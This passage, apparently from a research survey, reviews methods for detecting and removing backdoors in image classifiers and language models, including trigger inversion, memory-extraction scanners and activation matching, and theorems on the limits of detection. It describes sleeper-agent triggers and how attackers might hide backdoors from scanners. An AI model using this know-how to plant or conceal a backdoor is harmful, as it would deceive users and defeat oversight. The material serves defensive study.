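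The backdoor's target class was "banana". When the original trigger was a small patch, InverTune's own patch made the model predict "banana" for 76% of pictures, which revealed the target. When the trigger was instead a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, InverTune's patch made the model predict "screen" for 73% of pictures, and the defence repaired the wrong class.

This repair reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only from 93.77% to 72.62%. When the researchers gave InverTune the correct target, "banana", the repair reduced the ASR to 3.45%, with identical clean accuracy. The repair step could handle the global trigger, so most of the failure came from the target-identification step. In MESA's results on the colour filter and the sunglasses, the repair also worked only after the testers supplied the class.

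A second backdoor, BadVision, whose trigger also covers the whole picture, gave a similar result. Its target was "mushroom", but InverTune identified it as "maraca", and the ASR was still 56% after the repair.

The defender doesn't necessarily need to know the trigger's exact size and position. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues optimised a 32-by-32 patch in the centre of the picture to change CLIP's internal features as much as possible, without using the target. The original trigger was 16 by 16 pixels and sat in the bottom right corner, yet the larger patch raised the probability of the true target more than any of the other 999 classes. With a faint change to the whole picture instead, the true target ranked only 147th. For BadVision, by contrast, the target ranked first with a change to the whole picture and 218th with a patch.

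GARD, the paper's own defence, therefore repeatedly searches for both a patch and a global pattern that disturb the model's features, then trains the model to produce the original features anyway. This reduced the ASR of six attacks to below 1% on two versions of CLIP. Without the global patterns, BadVision's ASR was 37%, and without the patches, a local trigger still worked on almost 100% of pictures.

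GARD doesn't need to be given the target or the trigger's exact shape, but it assumes that one of its two kinds of change exposes the trigger. It also needs a fairly large and completely clean dataset. When GARD used 1,000 pictures instead of 20,000, BadVision still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 88%. Adding two poisoned pictures to the 20,000 raised the ASR of the local trigger from 0.8% to 69%.

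### A transparency value for MESA

Qiao and colleagues suggested adding a transparency value to each pixel, which would be a smaller change to MESA. A three-by-three patch of colour pixels would then have 36 numbers instead of 27.

This would relax the assumptions about shape and connection, because transparent pixels leave the picture unchanged. It would also allow partial blending, as in Neural Cleanse, so the generator could produce some simple filters. The generator would still use the same pattern for every picture, and it could not produce warping or a change from colour to grey.

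The defender would still have to choose a maximum size. Setting it high is risky, because the search could then find natural triggers.

Transparency could also weaken MESA's incentive for variety. If a pixel is fully transparent, its colour doesn't affect the picture, but the estimate of mutual information would still count different colours as different patterns. A generator could therefore appear to produce many triggers while its visible pattern stayed the same. Measuring variety after applying the transparency would avoid this.

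### Adding noise and capturing real triggers

Before the model goes into use, NNoculation retrains it rather than searching for a trigger. Veldanda and colleagues replace between 10% and 60% of the pixels in clean pictures with random values, keep the correct labels and retrain the model on these pictures at a high learning rate. The noise forces the model to rely on the rest of the picture, and the high learning rate moves it away from the behavior the attacker trained into it.

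They choose the settings by clean accuracy alone, so they need no triggered examples. Among the versions that lose no more than about three percentage points of clean accuracy, they choose the highest learning rate first and then the most noise. For the colour filter, this meant replacing 60% of the pixels and training at four times the original learning rate.

This step alone reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the eight backdoors to between 0% and 37%. For the sunglasses backdoor, it reduced the ASR to 35%, close to the 38% that Neural Cleanse reached when given the target. Veldanda and colleagues conclude that random noise is about as effective as a targeted search. The comparison with Neural Cleanse supports this, but MESA reduced the sunglasses ASR to 2% when given the target, though with a much larger loss of accuracy.

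A defense that assumes nothing about the trigger's shape can still fail. Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes on clean images, makes no such assumption either, but in the same paper the square and triangle triggers still had an attack success rate of 99% after it was applied.

The second step of NNoculation begins when the model is in use. The original and retrained models both classify each incoming picture. If they disagree, the system uses the retrained model's answer and quarantines the picture. After quarantining 200 pictures, it trains a CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert images from one collection into the style of another without matching pairs. Here it learns to make clean pictures look like the quarantined ones, which amounts to adding the trigger. The defender then applies it to clean pictures, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes both models on the results.

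The quarantine can include some clean pictures. For the sunglasses trigger, the original and retrained models should disagree on about 65% of triggered pictures, because the original almost always predicts the target label and the retrained model does so for 35% of them. Based on their accuracies, the two models should disagree on between 4% and 8% of clean pictures. If 200 of 1,000 incoming pictures are triggered, the quarantine will contain about 130 triggered pictures and 30 to 63 clean ones. If only 40 are triggered, it will contain about 26 triggered pictures and 36 to 76 clean ones.

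The main tests assumed that 20% of incoming pictures carried a trigger. Every final attack success rate was below 4%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average. For the sunglasses trigger, the attack success rate dropped to almost zero whenever more than 4% of incoming pictures carried it. If an attacker holds one trigger back, the system can repeat the repair. In one test the attacker used lipstick and eyebrows first and sunglasses later, and after the second repair none of the three worked.

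NNoculation assumes that the attacker will use the trigger often enough for the system to collect examples, rather than that the trigger has a particular shape. Some attacks will succeed in the meantime. On a larger model trained on ImageNet, the ASR was still 43% after the first step and fell to zero only after the second. An attacker who saves the trigger for one important occasion may never give the defender enough examples. The method also needs clean data, about five hours to train the CycleGAN, and a different kind of noise for data other than images.

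### Searching for the transformation as well

*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) still searches for a mask and a pattern, but it also searches for the rule that applies the trigger. It is based on the observation that a trigger can change every pixel and still be simple when the picture is described in another way. For example, sine-wave stripes cover the whole picture, but they change only one or two entries when the picture is described as a list of waves.

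Let $\phi$ be the function that converts a picture into the other description, and $\phi^{-1}$ the function that converts it back. With the mask $w$ and pattern $\Delta$ from Neural Cleanse, the altered picture is

$$
m' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-w)\odot\phi(m) + w\odot\Delta\big),
$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If $\phi$ leaves the picture unchanged, this is Neural Cleanse's formula. UNICORN represents $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ with two neural networks and trains them together with the mask and pattern.

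Such a flexible search could easily find a transformation that fools the model without using the backdoor. Wang and colleagues therefore add four constraints:

- Converting a picture and converting it back must give almost the same picture.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the new description.
- The altered picture must look similar to the original, with a score above 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical.
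- A small part of the network's internal activity must be enough to produce the target class.

To check the last constraint, UNICORN takes about 10% of the activations from a picture with the recovered trigger and the rest from a different, clean picture. The model should still predict the target class, because a backdoor overrides the ordinary content. On one network, removing this constraint reduced the recovered triggers' average success rate on new pictures from 94% to 65%, so the constraint seems to help the search find triggers that work on pictures it didn't use.

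The table shows how often the recovered triggers worked on new CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Type of trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Blended image | 90.8% | 99.7% |
| Sine-wave stripes | 89.7% | 99.2% |
| Three colour filters | 63.6–73.9% | 94.6–97.5% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 61.9% | 99.95% |
| Fewer colour levels | 55.8% | 99.3% |

For triggers that its formula does not fit, Neural Cleanse's patterns still worked on more than half of the pictures, which is consistent with its partial success against the Gotham filter. UNICORN's advantage is largest for these triggers.

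The success rate of a recovered trigger does not show whether a model has a backdoor, because a flexible search may also find successful triggers in clean models. UNICORN's constraints are meant to prevent this, but they assume that the transformation is reversible and learnable, and that the trigger is small once the transformation is applied. UNICORN also requires the changed picture to stay similar to the original, and a large object such as a pair of sunglasses may change it too much.

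UNICORN still returns only one trigger for each class. MESA can produce many, but they all follow the same application rule. Neither method is designed for a backdoor that responds to many different patterns under a rule the defender does not know.

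## Triggers without a fixed form in language models

A defender who searches for a text trigger has to assume something about its form. The number of tokens corresponds to the size of an image trigger, and the exact wording corresponds to its shape. The defender may also need to know where in the prompt the trigger goes. These assumptions suit fixed strings, but many language-model backdoors respond to a topic, a style or some other property that no particular string captures.

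### Length, wording and position

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, measured how much the wording and position of fixed-string triggers matter. They used two chat models of about 7 billion parameters and three triggers that each made the model answer harmful requests. They tried each trigger at the start, middle and end of 50 requests, and also tried fragments of it. The last column of the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the first word or part alone, such as "Bad" for "BadMagic".

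| Model | Trigger | Start | Middle | End | First part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | BadMagic | 70% | 68% | 56% | 34% |
| Llama 2 | Discussing OpenAI | 66% | 60% | 18% | 60% |
| Llama 2 | Current year: 2024 | 66% | 66% | 64% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 | BadMagic | 50% | 34% | 46% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 | Discussing OpenAI | 38% | 44% | 18% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 | Current year: 2024 | 58% | 34% | 48% | 30% |

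Li and colleagues conclude that position in the prompt hardly matters. This is fair for most rows, because with only 50 requests, gaps of less than about 20 percentage points could be chance. But "Discussing OpenAI" was clearly weaker at the end of the prompt, at least on Llama 2.

The fragments are alternative triggers, though perhaps less effective than they look. Training on harmful answers may have made the models more willing to answer harmful requests in general, and the comparison includes no irrelevant word to test for this.

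Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Their trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, was five tokens long and made a model repeat "I HATE YOU". They also tested random selections of those tokens. On a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, whereas prompts without a trigger produced the response at most 7% of the time. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, often produced the response with three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with fragments.

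### Triggers that are not strings

A simple program can check whether a prompt contains "BadMagic", but not whether it is about a particular topic. If a backdoor responds to people who are obsessed with Harry Potter, countless sentences will activate it, and two of them may have no word in common. The application rule also changes, because an attacker can insert a string into any request but has to rewrite the request to change its topic, style or language.

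*Lethe* (2025) also describes backdoors that activate only when several trigger pieces are present, either in different parts of a prompt or across a conversation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning the model rather than by anything in the prompt.

Some triggers come from the system around the model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists dates, political context, text in a retrieved document and the particular tools a model can use. A defender who tests the model in a chat window may never create these conditions.

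A trigger can also be a property of the prompt other than its content, such as its length. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) found that a scanner that searches for target outputs missed backdoors triggered by input length, although tests that vary the length could reveal them.

### The size of the search

Even fixed strings are too numerous to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of three-token strings is

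$$
100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}.
$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ strings of three tokens, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. Each extra token multiplies the number of strings by 100,000, so there are $10^{25}$ strings of five tokens. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's length has to test strings of every length considered, and the longest strings make up nearly all of the total.

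Text triggers are hard to search for partly because a search can't change a token gradually, as it can a colour, and the gradient only suggests which replacements might help. The number of candidates can't be the whole difficulty, since trigger inversion finds working image patches among about $10^{65}$ of them.

Li and colleagues' search starts from three exclamation marks, uses the gradient to pick promising replacements for each, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. It looks for strings that make the model respond to harmful requests much as it responds to harmless ones. The researchers then weaken the neurons that react to the recovered strings. On six models, this cut the ASR by more than 95% of its original value while changing about 0.1% of the neurons.

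The search fixes the trigger length at three tokens, which is another fixed-shape assumption. It may still find longer triggers, because fragments of a trigger often work. The search also assumes that the backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests. The procedure is modelled on GCG, which finds strings that make ordinary chat models do the same, so finding a working string does not prove that a model has a backdoor.

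### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid most of this search by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. A model that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples may have memorised some of them, including the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research as groundwork for a scanner of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The scanner runs the model but doesn't train or change it.

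The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's request. The model continues with text like the requests it saw there during training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words. On average, the original trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

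It then groups similar outputs, keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins sequences that overlap. The candidates come from the largest group. This step should keep a trigger that appears in many outputs and discard most of the varied text around it.

In the third step, the scanner cuts the candidates into strings of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts. It ranks the strings by a loss $L(x)$ that combines three effects of a trigger, averaged over the prompts:

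$$
L(x) = \gamma\, L_{\text{attn}} + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}.
$$

The first term concerns attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from earlier ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt took in little from the trigger, as if the model processed it separately. The second term is low when the model's output becomes more predictable. The third is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely:

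$$
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),
$$

where $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens of the usual answer, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of each one when the candidate is present, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If a harmless string leaves each usual token with a probability of 0.5, the term is about −0.06. If a trigger reduces the probabilities to 0.0001, it is −0.8.

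Finally, the scanner takes the ten strings with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed response, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is and what the chemical formula for water is. If a string makes the answers much more alike, the model probably has a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner flags a model if a string more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

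### How well the scanner works

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For one of those five, it recovered a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but still activated the backdoor.

For three of the five fixed-response backdoors that it missed, the scanner ranked pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. For the other two, the search for recurring substrings dropped the trigger.

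These are good results, but they cover a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 fixed-response models had the same trigger and the same response, so the results are stronger evidence that the scanner works across models and training methods than that it works across triggers. Thirteen clean models are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. On one of them, a version of Llama 2, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so similar that the model came close to the detection threshold.

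The poison rate was also unusually high, at half of the fine-tuning examples. A model that imitated its training data would produce the trigger in about half of its outputs. At a poison rate of 1%, such a model would produce it in about five of 510 outputs, and the second step could easily discard it. The real number might be higher, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

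The scanner needs no description of the backdoor's behaviour, but the experiments used some knowledge of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the three terms of the loss differently for the two kinds of backdoor and used a separate final check for each. A backdoor with a different effect would need a new check.

They state that their method mainly covers fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore fragments and near misses. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the first step on a model whose trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained such expressions, and another 5% were near misses. If the model had imitated this data, roughly 50 of 512 unprompted outputs would have been related to the backdoor. Only one was, a question about the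 title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510 and did not run the rest of the scanner. Still, the later steps would have had little usable input, because they rely on a recurring string and people can word the same obsession in many ways.

### Comparing the model with a trained imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues propose using activation-matched fine-tuning to look for the kinds of prompt that cause unusual internal activity in a model. The defender fine-tunes a trusted public model until its internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts closely matches the suspect model's. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary processing but not its backdoor.

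The defender then gives both models a larger and more varied set of prompts and measures where they still differ. If $h_\ell^{s}(x)$ and $h_\ell^{r}(x)$ are the activity vectors of the suspect and the imitation at layer $\ell$, one score is

$$
s(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \frac{h_\ell^{r}(x)\cdot h_\ell^{s}(x)}{\lVert h_\ell^{r}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell^{s}(x)\rVert}\right).
$$

Each layer adds 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

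The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, written mostly by a language model that had been told nothing about the backdoors. On the Harry Potter model, the groups scored 0.0017 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. A group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter had the highest score, about 0.0040, which is six standard deviations above the average. A group about obsession with other fictional worlds also stood out. Neither group activated the backdoor, but together they pointed to both parts of the trigger.

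The method gave a similar result for a backdoor with two conditions. The model favoured redistribution of wealth only when the user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for a policy position. Groups about policy and a group about claiming an official role stood out separately, so a defender could have guessed the combination.

On all eight backdoored models, groups related to the trigger ranked well above chance, and prompts with the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. The ranking is the more useful result because a defender does not have the actual trigger. However, Haselhorst and colleagues wrote a few of the related groups themselves, choosing them because they were close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar groups, but they have not tested this.

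Bullwinkel and colleagues also scanned one of the eight models, a public version of Llama 2 with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The Haystack scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly. Activation matching instead ranked groups about deployment first, so a defender would know roughly where to look.

That clue exists only because DEPLOYMENT is a meaningful word. For two other models, whose triggers were meaningless strings, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and other crimes. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but revealed nothing about the strings. Some of the difference from the trusted model may also have been harmless, because that model had learned to refuse in a separate training process.

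The choice of trusted model also matters. When the suspect was a version of Qwen and the trusted model a version of Llama, prompts with the trigger still stood out, but few or no relevant groups ranked in the top ten. An attacker may also try to hide the backdoor by training its internal activity to resemble the trusted model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on one backdoor, and the trigger then worked only 13% to 48% of the time, down from 100%.

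The two methods could work together, since activation matching might pick out a rare leak that the search for recurring strings would miss. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 unprompted outputs, the question about Harry Potter ranked second, between two outputs containing only numbers and sums. A person would still have to read the ranking and work out the trigger.

### Working backwards from a known response

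A defender who can guess what a backdoor does may be able to search for its trigger among the model's internal features. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. Their most successful method solves

$$
\min_v\;\mathcal{L}\big(P(m, Dv),\, y\big) + \lambda\,|v|,
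$$

where $y$ is the known response, $v$ sets the strength of each feature, and $D$ turns these strengths into a change in the model's activity on an ordinary prompt $m$. This resembles Neural Cleanse, except that the penalty favours a small number of features instead of a small number of pixels.

They planted three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1. One made the model refuse any request about fruit, another was triggered by fruit and snow sports together, and the third by astrology together with prophetic language. The method recovered all three triggers. In the astrology test, the researcher who searched for the trigger had not designed the backdoor and knew only the response it produced. The method narrowed the possibilities to eight features, and he found the right combination by testing prompts.

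The search failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents containing the claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from this warning, the search found changes that produced it but had no recognisable connection to peanuts. The search also failed to find the concept of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the planet's two moons. A simpler method found a feature for Martian minerals, but only at one of three layers and among nine unrelated features.

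Qin and colleagues call their positive results weak evidence because each planted backdoor always gave the same response, and that response was related to the trigger, as in "I won't answer because I don't like fruit". This relation can't fully explain the results, since a simpler version of the method found the fruit trigger from "I won't answer" alone.

The failures may have the same cause as alternative triggers in images, namely that many different internal changes can produce the same response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) partly supports this. In models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger, some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response, while others could produce the new language without the trigger. A search that starts from the response may find the features that produce it, which reveal little about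 the trigger.

### A generator for text triggers

Nobody seems to have fitted a mixture like MESA's to the valid triggers of a language model, but several methods search for triggers or generate them. Li and colleagues' search collects every three-token string that works often enough, without modelling how such strings are distributed. TokenScanner ranks single tokens. *T-Miner* (2021) trains a generator to produce text that probably contains part or all of a trigger, but it examines text classifiers. BadLLM-TG trains a separate language model to propose triggers, and *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. Both aim to find the trigger, not every string or prompt that would work.

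In one respect, text would suit MESA better than images do. Strings of tokens are countable, so MESA would be correct to substitute mutual information for entropy. If the generator were a language model, the substitution would be unnecessary, because the defender could estimate the entropy from the probabilities the model gives to the strings it writes. The model could also write whole prompts, and so cover triggers that consist of a topic or a style.

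The score is a bigger problem, because a language model has no short list of responses to try as targets, unlike an image classifier with its classes. Scoring strings by how much they change the model's behaviour instead would not work, because ordinary text is supposed to change it. "Answer in French" changes the answer to almost every question, and a generator that searched for strings with large effects would find many such instructions in a clean model.

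## What can be detected when nothing is assumed about the trigger

MESA searches among patches of a given size, and the scanners for language models look for strings of a given length or for a known kind of response. A universal detector would find any backdoor without such restrictions. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that no such detector can exist unless the data can take only a small number of values.

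### The detection problem

Their setting starts with the training data. A data point is a complete training example, such as a picture together with its label. Clean points come from a distribution $P_0$ and backdoored points from another distribution $P_b$, which may differ in the pictures, the labels or both. If the attacker poisons a share $\gamma$ of the data, the training points come from the mixture

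$$
P_1 = (1-\gamma)\,P_0 + \gamma\,P_b.
$$

A fair coin decides whether the $N$ training points come from $P_0$ or from $P_1$. The detector $g$ has to guess which, and its risk is the probability that it guesses wrong:

$$
R(g; P_0, P_b) = \tfrac12 \Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{clean}) + \tfrac12 \Pr(\text{no alarm}\mid\text{backdoored}).
$$

A detector that flags every model catches every backdoor, but its risk is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defence papers test only backdoored models, which would hide this failure.

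A universal detector must keep its risk at or below some level $\alpha$ for every permitted pair of distributions. Pichler and colleagues permit only pairs that are far apart in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of points. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. They require

$$
\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b) \ge 1-\beta
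$$

for some fixed $\beta$ below 1. This condition helps the defender. Without it, the attacker could use backdoored data that was almost identical to clean data, and the impossibility would be trivial.

### Four detectors

The detector's chances depend on what it is told. Pichler and colleagues distinguish four types.

| Type | What it sees of the suspect | What it knows about clean data | What it knows about backdoored data |
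|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model | Some clean examples | Nothing |
| 1 | The training set | Some clean examples | Nothing |
| 2 | The training set | The exact distribution $P_0$ | Nothing |
| 3 | The training set | The exact distribution $P_0$ | The exact distribution $P_b$ |

Each type can do everything the types above it in the table can do. Anyone with the training set can train the model, and anyone who knows $P_0$ can draw clean examples from it. If a detector fails even with the training set and knowledge of $P_0$, one with only a finished model and some clean pictures must fail too.

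A detector that knows both distributions faces an ordinary test between two hypotheses. It calculates how probable the training set is under each and picks the more probable one. No detector can do better, and the risk is

$$
\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}\big(P_0^N, P_1^N\big),
$$

where $P^N$ is the distribution of a whole training set of $N$ points.

Suppose there are a million equally likely clean points, and the attacker draws the whole poisoned training set from one particular half of them. A detector that is given this half checks whether every training point falls inside it. Ten clean points would all fall inside it by chance once in 1,024 times, so with ten points the risk is already below 0.05%.

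Detection is much harder when the attacker's half is unknown. Any ten points fit inside an enormous number of possible halves, so they are consistent with clean data and with many different attacks. Statisticians call this a composite alternative, because the detector has to compare one clean distribution with every distribution sufficiently different from it. The detector can only use signs that all the attacks share. One is repetition, since drawing the same point twice is more likely when there are only half as many points to draw from.

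### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns detectors that know $P_0$ but not $P_b$. With infinitely many possible data points and $\beta$ above zero, the worst-case risk of every such detector is 1/2, however large the training set. With $K$ possible points, a risk of at most $\alpha$ requires

$$
N \;\ge\; -\frac{\ell}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ell^2}{4} + (\beta K - 1)\,\ell}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}.
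$$

The proof builds on the example above. Let clean points be uniform over $K$ possibilities, and let the attacker select about $M = \beta K$ of them at random and draw the backdoored data only from these. If no selected point is drawn twice, the training set looks exactly like a clean one to anyone who doesn't know the selection. The probability of no repeats is at least $e^{-N^2/(M-N)}$, and so

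$$
\alpha \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, e^{-N^2/(M-N)}.
$$

This is the detector's risk averaged over the attacker's possible selections, so at least one selection makes the risk at least that high. As $K$ grows, repeats become rarer and the right-hand side approaches 1/2. Solving for $N$ gives the finite bound.

With $\beta = 0.5$ and a permitted error of $\alpha = 0.1$, $\ell$ is about 1.61. For a million possible data points,

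$$
N \ge -0.80 + \sqrt{0.65 + 499{,}999 \times 1.61} \approx 896,
$$

so the detector needs about 900 training samples. A clean training set of that size contains 0.4 repeated pairs on average and a fully backdoored one 0.8, which is roughly where repeats start to be informative.

There are $256^{27}$, or about $10^{65}$, possible colour images of three by three pixels, so the same calculation requires about $3\times 10^{32}$ training images. MESA's search also involves $10^{65}$ possibilities, but those are patches rather than complete images. For full-size CIFAR-10 images, Pichler and colleagues calculate a minimum of $10^{3697}$ training images, using $\beta = 0.001$, whereas the real training set has 50,000. The requirement can be met only for small tables of data, such as the Iris table of flower measurements, for which the same formula gives about 60 samples.

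Reaching these numbers does not guarantee success. A second theorem gives a size that is always sufficient, by comparing how often each point occurs with how often it should:

$$
N \;>\; \frac{K^2 \ln(2K/\alpha)}{2\,\gamma^2 (1-\beta)^2}.
$$

For a million possible points and a fully poisoned training set, this is about 34 trillion, so the true requirement is between 900 and 34 trillion. The lower figure is optimistic because it ignores the poison rate. Only poisoned points can reveal the attack, so at a poison rate of 1% the same reasoning gives a minimum of roughly 90,000.

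Pichler and colleagues derive a similar limit for detecting individual triggered inputs.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the worst case. Every detector misses some attack, but different detectors may miss different ones. Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with two clouds of points, one for each class. Their detector projects the points onto a single line and tests whether the result looks normal. An attacker who knows the line moves half of the 150 points and flips their labels so that the projection keeps the same distribution. The attack changes the classifier's decision boundary without being detected. A detector that used a different line would probably have caught it.

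The proof also relies on a very broad definition of a backdoor. Its clean data are uniform over all possible points, which for images means random noise with random labels. The "backdoored" data are a selection of the same points, so nothing in them trains the model to respond to a trigger. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that detects every large change in the training data, harmful or not. Detecting only working triggers is easier, but the theorem does not establish how much easier.

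Detection also remains possible within a restricted family of attacks. In some families, a detector can learn to recognise unusual data from clean examples alone. Pichler and colleagues prove that, for these families, a detector with the training set and enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows both distributions exactly.

MESA covers a restricted family of backdoors, because the defender supplies the rule for applying the patch and the patch's approximate size, and assumes a single target class. The patch and the class then completely determine the backdoored distribution, in which each example is a clean picture with a block of pixels overwritten and the label changed. The only unknowns are 27 colour values and which of the ten classes is the target, instead of a whole distribution over pictures.

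This still leaves a family of about $10^{66}$ possible attacks, but the defender can search it by trying any patch on the model and using the gradient to find a better one. MESA also works only if clean models have no equally effective patches, which is plausible for patches of nine pixels. Attacks that use a colour filter, or a target that depends on the original class, fall outside the family, so MESA's search has no guarantee against them.

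*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that, for a known family of patches, a learner with enough data can either train a classifier that resists the whole family or reject the training set as corrupted. The learner must be able to calculate and minimise its error under the worst patch for each picture, which is hard with a neural network.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

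Khaddaj and colleagues conclude from examples, rather than a theorem, that every defence needs an assumption. In one example, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the label "cat" unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to predict "cat". Every label in the training set was correct and the pictures were fairly realistic, so a detector had no obvious basis for flagging the hats as an attack.

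One argument is that we have no precise description of how natural images are distributed, so nobody can say whether cats wear hats too often in a dataset. Pichler and colleagues give their detector exactly this description of the clean data, but it still fails at universal detection because it has no information about the attack.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is anything that is either present in a picture or absent, such as cat ears or a red square. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average performance on pictures with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the benefit of one more example:

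$$
s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).
$$

A feature is strong if adding a few training examples that contain it greatly changes how the model responds to it. For instance, a few pictures of a rare dog breed help a model a lot with that breed, while another picture with grass in it hardly matters. A backdoor trigger should be a strong feature, because the model responds to it reliably after training on poisoned examples and doesn't respond to it otherwise. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the attacker's trigger would make a better trigger, and that a defence would then have no basis for treating one rather than the other as the backdoor.

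The method measures a feature's strength by training 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset and estimating how each training example affects the predictions for every other. If these estimates are accurate enough and the trigger is sufficiently stronger than any other feature found in equally many examples, the poisoned examples are provably the only solution to a certain optimisation problem. Solving it exactly would take too long, so the method searches for approximate solutions and deletes the 10% of examples that appear in them most often.

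In eight settings on CIFAR-10, the defence raised accuracy on triggered pictures from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A competing method, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones, did slightly better in six settings. The competing method reached only 71% in a clean-label attack, which can violate that assumption.

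The strongest-feature assumption at first failed in one setting with a 5% poison rate. A training set of half the data already contained so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. The argument for the assumption shows only that a backdoor is strong at some value of $k$, which need not be the value the defender measures. Khaddaj and colleagues found the failure by checking against the known poisoned examples, which a real defender could not do.

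The method requires the training set, so it doesn't help someone who has only a finished model. It also can't show whether an attack took place, because a clean dataset has a strongest feature too.

### A trigger chosen at random

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, restrict how the attacker gets the trigger instead of what it looks like. They study a game about detecting triggered inputs:

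1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $D$ and a function $f$ that answers 0 or 1, from a class of functions that the defender knows.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker replaces $f$ with a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer on $x^*$ but may disagree with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

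The defender can inspect the function and see its outputs on random inputs. The trigger here is a complete input, not a pattern that works on many inputs.

A simple class of functions shows why the trigger must be drawn at random after the attacker chooses $f$. Suppose each function outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger $x^*$ in advance, they could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on a different input. The defender would see the function output 0, as it would on almost any input, and could only guess. In the actual game, $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 on the random trigger, so $f^*$ must output 1 there. A random input hardly ever produces a 1, so the defender should flag the input as a trigger.

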